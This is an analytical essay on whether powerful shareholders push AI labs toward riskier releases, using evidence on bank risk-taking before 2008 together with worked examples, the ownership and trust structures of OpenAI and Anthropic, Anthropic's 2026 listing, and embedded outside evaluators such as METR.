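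Managers of private banks might also have been too cautious, avoiding difficult decisions for what economists call a quiet life. Stock market pressure could then have moved risk closer to the best level for shareholders. Falato and Scharfstein could not fully rule this out in 2015, but they found that the effect was stronger when interest rates were low and risky borrowers paid little extra. Under those conditions, banks struggle to profit from ordinary lending, so managers under pressure have more reason to take risks. The quiet-life explanation does not predict this pattern and is also hard to reconcile with the later fall in profits.

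Finally, owners who run a private bank may become less careful after selling some of their shares, because they have less to lose. But they would also have less to lose after selling to another private bank, and Falato and Scharfstein found no increase in risk after such sales.

### Damage to local economies

The mortgage study also provides evidence of external harm, meaning harm to people who neither own a company nor deal with it. The 2026 article reports that the extra risk affected employment and consumption in American counties. The 2019 draft compared counties by the share of mortgages that came from listed banks in 2002, before the boom. The share was 92% in a typical high-exposure county and 70% in a typical low-exposure one. The draft estimates that this difference lowered the yearly change in house prices by about 3 percentage points between 2007 and 2010, and the yearly change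 in employment by just over half a point. Car and retail sales suffered too.

Listed banks might have preferred counties that were already prone to booms and busts. Falato and colleagues addressed this partly by using differences in state laws on branches of out-of-state banks. Listed banks had a larger market share in states that made it easier for out-of-state banks to enter. The researchers also compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state border, which had similar economies before the boom. With both methods, they confirmed that exposure to listed banks made the downturn worse, but they found no clear effect on the local economy during the boom. The first method could still mislead if the laws affected counties in other ways, such as by increasing competition between lenders.

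The larger boom might have made up for the deeper downturn, so the draft also measured changes over the whole period from 2003 to 2010, focusing on listed banks whose chief executives talked most about the short term. In counties more exposed to these banks, house prices ended about 5 percentage points lower and employment about 3.5 points lower than in less exposed counties. These estimates leave out any gains to shareholders who lived elsewhere, so they don't show whether the lending did more harm than good overall. But they suggest that the risk was excessive for the counties themselves, where many of the people who lost their jobs had neither owned shares in the banks nor taken out mortgages from them.

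## Would the owners of an AI lab want it to be cautious?

The owners of an AI lab have a reason to keep it careful, because a disaster that bankrupted the lab would wipe out their investment. Bank shareholders had the same reason for caution before 2008, but they did not prevent the risks that then caused shares in the world's large banks to lose about half their value on average.

The research on banks suggests an argument that powerful owners could make a lab more dangerous:

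1. Limited liability caps the owners' losses.
2. Much of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people.
3. Owners can steer the lab's managers.
4. Therefore, the more power owners have, the more risk the lab will take.

As at banks, stronger shareholder power would increase risk-taking at an AI lab only if managers left alone would be more cautious than the owners. That is uncertain at a lab whose founders badly want to be first with a powerful new model. If the founders want to take more risk than their investors do, giving investors more power could make the lab safer.

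### A worked example

Suppose a lab is worth 1,000 and must decide whether to release a new model. A successful release adds 50 to its value. With probability p, however, the model causes harm of 20,000. The lab then pays out everything it has in compensation and goes bankrupt, and other people bear the remaining 19,000. The average gains are

owners: 50(1 − p) − 1,000p

society: 50(1 − p) − 20,000p.

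The owners come out ahead if p is below about 4.8%, but society as a whole, including the owners, does so only if p is below about 0.25%.

| Probability of disaster | Owners' average gain | Society's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 47.9 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 39.5 | −150.5 |
| 6% | −13 | −1,153 |

Owners would therefore restrain the lab to some extent. They would refuse a 6% chance of disaster, but they would accept a 1% chance because 190 of the average loss falls on other people.

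The example leaves out the benefit to people who use the model. If a successful release were worth another 150 to them, society's limit would rise to about 1%. Owners ignore benefits to others as well as harm, so a lab could in principle be too cautious. The argument from banks applies when the possible harm to outsiders outweighs their possible benefit.

Suppose the chief executive holds 1% of the shares, worth 10, and her job and reputation are worth another 10 to her. She would refuse the release if p were above about 2.4%, but owners who could overrule her would approve it up to 4.8%. Weakening the owners would therefore make this lab safer, but not safe enough, because her limit is still about ten times society's.

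Some evidence from outside banking also links weaker shareholder power to less risk. In parts of Europe, especially Denmark, some ordinary businesses are owned by nonprofit foundations whose boards choose their own successors. *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024) reports that these businesses generally perform as well as others, often with somewhat less risk, though it calls the evidence mixed. Lower risk for a business's owner also does not necessarily mean lower risk for the public.

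A rule like double liability would do less here than in the earlier bank example, where a small extra charge made owners choose safety. If the lab's owners had to pay a further 1,000 after a disaster, their limit would fall only to 2.4%. They would have to owe a further 19,000 before they wanted the same limit as society.

### How a lab's finances differ from a bank's

If a release would add G to the lab's value and the owners' stake is worth V, the owners gain on average when p is below G/(G + V). The next table changes one condition at a time, while society's limit stays at about 0.25%.

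| Change to the example | Owners approve up to |
|---|---|
| None | 4.8% |
| Debts have cut the owners' stake to 100 | 33% |
| Larger future profits raise their stake to 10,000 | 0.5% |
| Holding back would lose 100 to a rival | 14% |
| A rescue would save half the owners' stake | 9% |
| Holding back would win 20 of extra business | 2.9% |

Labs have no insured depositors, and they have relied much more on their owners' money than banks do. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had raised $141 billion, partly through notes that convert into shares, and still had $131 billion when it filed to list its shares in October 2026 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reportedly raised another $11 billion the following month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Owners with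 this much to lose are more like the owners of the bank with 30 of equity than those of the bank with 8.

However, labs have taken on obligations that work somewhat like debt. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing. With chip leases, its commitments come to as much as $750 billion. It must pay much of this no matter how little computing it needs, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, although that was 14 times as much as a year earlier.

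If demand for AI fell sharply, these commitments could wipe out most of the value of the owners' stake. The owners would then have little left to lose, like the owners of the thrifts in the 1980s, and might welcome a rushed release that could save the company. Unlike insured depositors, the cloud providers have a reason to watch for this, because nobody has promised to pay them if the lab can't.

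Partners carry some of the financial risk too. Oracle, which provides computing for OpenAI, raised $20 billion in November and said that its contract with the lab was fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). In July, SiliconANGLE reported that the chipmaker Nvidia might guarantee a $250 billion loan for an OpenAI data center campus (2026, *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus*). A lab's own accounts may therefore understate how much borrowing depends on its success. Even so, a lab with large cash reserves and a high market value is much less leveraged than a bank.

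The prospect of future profits is probably the strongest financial reason for a lab's owners to want caution. A valuation of $1.25 trillion makes sense only if investors expect enormous profits later, and they would lose those profits if a disaster closed the company. Demsetz and colleagues found that American banks took less risk when their expected future profits were worth more, and the same reasoning should apply to labs.

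The restraint weakens if the rewards for taking risks also grow. If a lab worth 10,000 stood to gain 500 from a release instead of 50, its owners would again accept a 4.8% chance of disaster. Society's limit would also rise, to about 2.4%, because the release would create more value. This would narrow the gap between owners and society but not close it.

Competition can also give owners a reason to hurry to protect future profits. Keeley argued that banks took more risk in the 1980s because competition had made their licences less valuable. An AI lab's future profits may depend on staying ahead of its rivals, so waiting also puts those profits at risk. In the example, an owner who expected to lose 100 to a rival by holding back would accept a 14% chance of disaster.

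Anthropic has warned investors that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the company will not slow down alone, and says it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to build AI that improves itself. Mark, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a lab that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its computing. He quotes Anthropic, which explained that it dropped an earlier safety guarantee because unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

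These statements describe incentives, not how much investors have changed any lab's decisions. Managers and staff may feel the same pressure even if owners don't push them. McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out that caution at one lab does little good if another releases something just as dangerous. An owner who believes this has even less reason to ask for restraint.

Stock market pressure for quick results could affect AI labs much as it affected listed banks. Safety testing costs money and delays revenue, and investors can't easily see how much danger it has removed. A manager who cuts testing can therefore report better results for years, as a bank manager can by relaxing lending standards. But the same pressure might also lead a lab to cut long-term research, including research on more dangerous systems.

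### Who would pay for a disaster

Limited liability matters only if the harm could exceed what the lab can pay. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies have legal reasons to list every possible danger, so these warnings are not estimates of probability. But they show that a leading lab takes the possibility of harm larger than any insurer could cover seriously.

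Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else. A prospectus is written for people who might buy the shares, so harm to others matters in it mainly if it could cost the company money. Owners who care only about their investment would likewise judge a disaster mainly by what it could cost the company.

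Smaller accidents are different because the government can make the company pay for them. *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (Armour and Gordon, 2014) explains why the law can restrain ordinary companies better than banks. When a large bank fails, the failure itself harms the economy, so governments try to prevent it, and the bank's owners may escape some of the cost. An oil leak does its harm before any bankruptcy, so the government can make the company pay even if this threatens to bankrupt it.

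Their example is the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The American government warned BP that it might lose its right to drill in the country, and the company agreed to set up a fund for victims. By 2013, BP had recorded $42.7 billion in costs from the spill. A lab worth more than $1 trillion could pay a bill of that size, and the loss would fall on its owners, so they have good reason to prevent such accidents.

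This works less well if the law doesn't make the lab pay. Armour and Gordon note that courts mostly compensate people for direct physical harm and usually not for purely financial losses. Their footnote gives faulty software as an example of a product outside finance that could cause such losses. In 2012, for example, a software failure at the Royal Bank of Scotland stopped transactions on more than 17 million accounts for three days. If an AI system caused a similar failure across many companies, most of those who lost business might have no claim against its developer. The owners' losses could then be far smaller than the harm, even if the lab could afford to pay.

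Regulators could require more caution than owners want, but owners may want to weaken regulation. Armour and Gordon argue that when managers focus closely on the share price, lobbying for looser rules can be a cheaper way to increase profits than reducing harm. More shareholder power could therefore put the public at more risk even if it never changed a lab's decision about a particular release.

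A government might also decide that a lab was too important to lose. Several proposals in 2026 would have brought the state and the labs closer together:

- In July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give American public funds 5% of their shares, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, a stake.
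- Anthropic and the White House had not discussed such a stake by then, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).
- President Trump said that the government might take stakes in both companies, but also threatened penalties for AI agents that go rogue, as Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported in October.

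A government that owned 5% of a lab would not be committed to rescuing it. The government would want the lab to survive, but would also bear much of the public cost of a disaster. The stake could even make the government stricter with the lab, unless the prospect of profit made it reluctant to regulate.

Other requests would come closer to a guarantee. The People United's campaign letter, *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, says that OpenAI's finance chief publicly urged a federal "backstop" for data center debt, and that the company asked the White House for tax credits and loans. The People United opposes a bailout, so its account is not neutral. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* and Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) also urge politicians to rule out a rescue in advance.

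Such campaigns show that some people consider a rescue possible, not that investors count on one. They are also mainly about a financial collapse, in which AI companies could not pay their debts. The prospect of such a rescue would encourage companies to borrow and expand, but it would make owners more willing to risk a public disaster only if they expected their shares to keep some value afterwards. A government can rescue a company by repaying its lenders and still leave its shareholders with nothing.

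Labs therefore have less borrowed money and weaker public guarantees, the two conditions that did most to encourage risk-taking at banks. But harm that falls on outsiders instead of owners may encourage risk-taking more at labs than at banks, because it could be so large. As the worked example shows, an owner can want too much risk even without debt or a bailout.

### Would customers reward caution?

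A lab's owners might still favor safety because a reputation for it brings in business. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that Anthropic courts business customers by emphasizing safety. Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* lists ways a safety failure could hurt investors, including lawsuits, tighter regulation and lost trust among business customers. If holding back a dangerous model would win 20 of extra business, the owners in the example would lower their limit from 4.8% to 2.9%.

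Concern for its reputation should do most to make a lab prevent failures that customers can see. A company that pays for an AI system will soon notice if the system deletes files or leaks data, and can switch to another supplier. But it can't easily tell whether a lab has lowered the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 0.2%. A lab can also look careful by publishing long safety reports while keeping to the same release schedule.

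A careful lab may also suffer for a rival's mistake. Anthropic warned that a serious incident at any leading lab could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. This gives labs a shared interest in safety, but it weakens each lab's own incentive to be cautious, because competitors get part of the benefit.

### Investors who own the rest of the economy

The strongest reply to the argument from banks is that many investors own shares in thousands of companies. An AI disaster would lower the value of those shares too, so the investors would bear some of the harm that falls outside the lab. Diversification would make them more cautious about a catastrophe, although it makes them less cautious about ordinary business risks.

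Armour and Gordon illustrate the point with a bank whose shares are worth $1 million. Its manager owns half, and diversified investors own the other half along with $100 million of shares in other companies. A risky strategy has a 90% chance of earning $333,000 and a 10% chance of destroying the bank. If the bank fails, all other shares fall by 10%.

| Average gain or loss | Manager | Diversified investors |
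|---|---|---|
| From shares in the bank | +$100,000 | +$100,000 |
| From shares in other companies | – | −$1,000,000 |
| Total | +$100,000 | −$900,000 |

The bank's share price still rises. Investors who sold their bank shares would still face the average loss of $1 million on everything else, but without the $100,000 gain. Each therefore does better by keeping the shares, even though all would be better off if the bank took less risk. A manager who follows the share price would conclude that investors approve of the risk.

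The same calculation makes a large difference in the lab example. Suppose investors own equal fractions of the lab and of every other company, and half of the outside harm, or 9,500, falls on those other companies. The investors would approve the release only if p were below about 0.5%, close to society's limit of 0.25%. If companies bore only a tenth of the outside harm, the investors would accept a p of up to 1.7%. Companies' share could be that small if the disaster mainly killed people or took away their freedom, because share prices reflect such losses poorly.

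Diversified owners would also have less reason to want the labs to race. A fund with shares in every leading lab gains little when one takes customers from another, and loses if competition makes all of them less careful.

This reply describes what investors ought to want, but the record of banks gives little reason to expect investors to act on it. Erkens and colleagues found that financial firms with more institutional ownership had taken more risk before the crisis. Their measure combined funds that hold shares in almost every company with funds that pick a few, so it does not directly test the effect of fully diversified owners. But widely diversified funds held bank shares too, and they did not prevent the crisis.

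Armour and Gordon give several reasons why investment funds might not press a bank to be careful. A fund that does so pays the whole cost, while competing funds that own the same shares benefit for free. Clients also judge funds against one another, so a crash that hurts every fund has little effect on any one fund's ranking. Most campaigns to change a company come from investors with large stakes in it, who usually want a higher share price. Funds could instead lobby together for stricter rules, but Armour and Gordon found little evidence that funds had done this after 2008.

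They therefore doubt that shareholder votes would be enough and propose making bank directors personally liable if their negligence contributes to large losses. They are more confident about the problem than about this solution. They also don't extend their argument to all dangerous companies, because liability and the threat of losing a licence can restrain a company such as BP.

Others are more hopeful about funds. Coffee (2021), in *The Future of Disclosure*, expects investors who own the whole market to resist companies that impose costs on the rest of it, though he notes that hedge funds and some other institutions remain undiversified. Gordon (2022), in *Systematic Stewardship*, argues that fully diversified funds should try to reduce risks to the whole economy.

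It is less clear whether directors may sacrifice one company's profits to benefit investors' other holdings when some of its shareholders don't own them. Gordon (2023) replied to critics that directors can already favor a controlling shareholder. He cited a case in which Sinclair Oil made a subsidiary pay dividends that Sinclair then spent on exploring for oil elsewhere. He suggested that directors should likewise be able to accommodate diversified investors' other interests.

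Owners normally can't lose more than they invested, but if AI caused human extinction, they would die too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. This estimate covers AI as a whole, not a single release. An owner who considered only money would accept a 10% chance of losing a stake of 1,000 if success added more than about 111, but hardly anyone would risk their own life at those odds for an 11% gain.

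But a small shareholder has almost no influence over whether the disaster happens. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales of why companies abandon their social aims. Suppose a bidder who plans to cut safety testing offers a shareholder $10 more than her shares are worth. She would pay $1,000 to stop the bidder, but there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that her shares will decide the outcome. Refusing is therefore worth 10 cents to her on average, so she sells. If enough others reason the same way, the bidder wins, even though they would all have preferred the safer company.

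Founders who control a lab do not have this problem, because their decisions can change the outcome. But according to the same chapter, taking power away from ordinary shareholders may not be enough. Labs depend on scarce researchers and on computing from large technology companies, and often give both groups a share in future profits. Staff who could leave for a rival and suppliers who could withhold computing may then push for profit as hard as any shareholder, even without a vote.

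## How much power investors have at OpenAI and Anthropic

Outside investors don't choose the board at OpenAI or Anthropic. Both are public benefit corporations, a US corporate form in which directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Investors without votes can still exert power by withholding money or computing resources.

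### Who chooses the directors

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI's business. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter, reports that the foundation appoints every director of the company and can veto major transactions. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also block the company's actions on safety and security. On those matters the company's directors must ignore investors' interests, and on others they may put the mission ahead of profit. However, all but one of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the people who could veto a decision would mostly be the ones who made it.

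Anthropic divides control between its seven founders and a trust. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses four of the company's seven directors, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026). The legal account *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the trust at first chose one of five directors and gained more seats as time passed and the company raised money. The trustees choose their own successors and hold no shares in the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that they also have no authority over the company's daily management or strategy. Their influence therefore comes mainly from choosing directors.

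Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before the shares began trading, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
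| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

General matters include electing the directors whom the trust does not choose. People who bought shares in the offering can vote, but according to the prospectus they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amazon and Google, two of the largest partners, hold non-voting shares.

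The founders together own roughly a tenth of the company but control more than half of the general votes, so in Laeven and Levine's terms, their voting rights far exceed their cash-flow rights. The gap will grow if they keep their pledge to give away 80% of their shares, because the Class F share will still carry 50.1% of the votes.

Ordinary shareholders gain influence in two situations. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share also disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The board would then divide into three groups elected in different years, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Even without the Class F share, other shareholders could not win a majority of the board while the trust kept its seats.

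### Can shareholders remove the trust?

The trust may be less secure than its special share suggests. Before the listing, Fried and Reiter described a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of stockholders end the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. An earlier forum post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

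Outsiders could not easily check how the switch worked. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a pseudonymous writer, loops (2026), found no such switch in the company's charter in early October. The charter allowed the trust's share to become an ordinary one only if the trust agreed. The writer inferred that the switch must be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public.

The listing may have changed who can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the October prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to do so. If the decision depends on general votes, outside investors have only 49.9% and can no longer overrule the trust without the founders. The trust would then be safer from outside investors than Fried and Reiter describe, but no safer from the founders and employees, whose work it is supposed to check.

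### November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their formal power to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, apparently in part because of concerns about safety. At the time, the directors of a nonprofit controlled the for-profit company, and its investors could not remove them. Microsoft had invested $10 billion in the company earlier that year.

After OpenAI's board fired Altman, about 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board gave in, Altman returned, and the directors who had fired him came under pressure to resign. The investors had no vote, but they got the chief executive they wanted because losing nine-tenths of the staff would have left the directors with little to govern.

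*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes Altman's return to Microsoft and to a workforce that OpenAI could not replace. It calls them "superstakeholders", a term for staff, suppliers and others to whom a company has given a significant stake in its future profits. But we can't tell how much that stake influenced employees, who may also have been loyal to Altman or thought that the board had treated him badly. Some who threatened to resign might not have done so.

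### Are the guardians too weak or too strong?

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes that special governance structures probably won't stop these companies from drifting towards profit. The economists Hart and Zingales suggested that a founder could protect a company's social aims with measures such as shares with unequal votes or a board like a charitable foundation's. The chapter objects that these measures all take power from shareholders but not from superstakeholders.

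Anthropic's listing documents offer some support for this objection. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). That gives Anthropic reason to raise revenue quickly, even if the investor who sets the targets has no vote. The listing documents also cap Amazon's stake at 12%, but the cap doesn't reduce Anthropic's dependence on Amazon as a supplier.

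Fried and Reiter agree that guardians may do too little, but warn that they may also do too much. The guardians at both companies choose their own successors and can sacrifice profits that belong to others. Because they don't answer to investors or share in the gains, they may harm both investors and their own mission.

Their main precedent is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, it agreed to let a group of independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, these directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several American states followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022, Unilever overruled the directors and gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream, so the directors could no longer stop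 sales they considered wrong.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. The attempt to fire Altman nearly wiped out the investors' stakes, and some of the researchers most concerned about safety later left to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI may have become less safe as a result. They expect Anthropic's kill switch to discourage its trustees from acting rashly, and note that OpenAI's investors have no equivalent.

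The harm to investors is clearer than the harm to safety. The researchers may have left because the board tried to fire Altman or because it failed, and nobody knows what OpenAI would have done under another chief executive. Two cases are also too few to show how such guardians usually behave.

A kill switch would discourage trustees from making useful interventions as well as rash ones. In the earlier lab example, owners gained on average from a release with a 1% chance of disaster, while society lost. Trustees who blocked that release would be doing their job, but they would also give investors a reason to remove them. Whether the switch is a good safeguard depends on whether rash interventions are worse than failures to intervene when needed, and Fried and Reiter give more weight to investors' losses than someone worried about a catastrophe would.

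Both views fit what happened in 2023, because OpenAI's directors had the power to start the dispute but not to win it. Giving guardians more legal authority would not have kept the staff from leaving.

### What the bank studies add

The bank studies suggest that investors will push for more risk if other people would bear much of the loss. They also give some reason to think that insulating managers from investors can reduce risk. Ferreira and colleagues found fewer bailouts at banks whose managers were hard to remove. Leung and colleagues found that banks became safer in states that allowed directors to consider creditors, employees and others. Public benefit corporations go further by requiring directors to consider the people the company affects.

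But these studies do not show that guardians choose well. The protected bank managers were probably cautious because they wanted to keep their jobs. A lab's founders may not share that motive if they badly want to be first. Gorton and Rosen argued that bank managers with too much protection from shareholders sometimes took risks the shareholders did not want.

Anthropic's trustees own no shares, so they don't profit from a gamble, but they also have no financial reason to study a difficult technical question or oppose people they know. In October 2026, the four trustees were the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. The experience of banks suggests this distinction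 matters, because boards that scored well on the usual measures of good governance did not protect their banks in 2007 and 2008.

### Anthropic after its listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported sales of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion. Nearly all of the money went to the company, and the rest went to existing shareholders. Two days before trading began, the company had planned a smaller sale at $70 to $78 a share. Buyers evidently did not mind having little say. Unequal voting rights have also become common. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

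Falato and Scharfstein found that banks took more risk after they listed, especially if their investors or chief executives cared about short-term results. In the 2016 draft of their paper, the increase was also larger at banks with fewer takeover defences. Outside investors would struggle to take over Anthropic against the wishes of its founders and trustees, so the threat of a takeover should put little pressure on it to take risks.

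The share price could still influence the people in charge. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offering price. A 1% rise adds about $200 million to a founder's wealth, compared with about $361,000 for the median bank chief executive in DeYoung and colleagues' study. The founders' pledge to give away most of their shares reduces their personal gain, but a higher price also increases the value of their gifts.

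Employees who own shares have a similar interest. Once a company goes public, they can see the value of their shares every day and eventually sell them on the open market. Like the executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman, employees who will soon be able to sell have reason to care about the current share price. They might prefer an early release that raises the price, even if it creates problems later.

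The bank evidence therefore implies that Anthropic will take more risk than if it had stayed private, mainly because its founders and staff care about the share price rather than because shareholders outvote them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, also expects the listing to put growing pressure on the company's governance.

Nobody has tested this prediction, and there are reasons to doubt it. The offering gave Anthropic about $90 billion of new capital, which gives its owners more to lose and makes the company less likely to need a rushed release to survive. The strongest evidence from banks comes from comparing many that listed with others that tried to list but didn't, while Anthropic is a single company with no close match. Profits at newly listed banks rose before they fell, so a good first year at Anthropic would be weak evidence against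 the prediction. Better evidence for it would be shorter testing before releases or more exceptions to Anthropic's own safety rules, compared with its past practice and with labs that are still private.

### Restraints that work better than owner power

The evidence from banking is stronger for making people risk more of their own money than for giving owners more votes. Large banks with more capital lost less in the crisis, and banks with double liability were less likely to get into trouble in the Depression. Labs already rely mostly on their owners' money, so a capital rule like those for banks would change little unless their computing commitments outgrew their capital. It would also do little about a disaster that cost many times what a lab is worth.

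Aldunate and colleagues suspected that double liability worked mainly by exposing the people who ran the bank to losses. At a lab, the closest equivalent would be to hold back some of the founders' and senior staff's shares for several years and cancel them if there is a serious accident. This would restrain the people who decide on releases, including those who want to take more risk than investors do.

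The case for independent risk control is reasonable but has less evidence behind it, because Aebi and colleagues' result for risk officers who reported to the board rests on very few banks. OpenAI's safety committee can block a decision, which few bank risk officers can do. But if its members also sit on the company's board, they may have approved the plan they are supposed to judge.

The members of Anthropic's board committee on safety and risk are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an Anthropic executive, but they depend on staff to tell them about dangers. If the bank result applies to labs, it matters whether safety staff can report to them directly. KSL reports that Anthropic has used an exemption from stock exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors.

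Outside examiners can find risks before they appear in a company's results, as they did at the newly listed banks in Falato and Scharfstein's study. But finding the risks was not enough to remove them, since those banks still did worse in the crisis.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, citing as a precedent the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had begun this work. Six METR employees have company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic wants evaluators to hold none of its shares. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs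 indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can remove confidential details.

These removals can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was allowed to list the kinds of important evidence it had to leave out, but readers have to trust its interpretation of that evidence.

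OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one of the agreements, which is for a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

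In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison with bank examiners. He argues that METR has too few people, that some of them have close social ties to staff at AI companies, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it has given METR. The last objection is the most serious. Bank examiners also keep their ratings confidential, but they work for agencies that can see all the evidence and close a bank. METR can warn the public but cannot make Anthropic delay a release.
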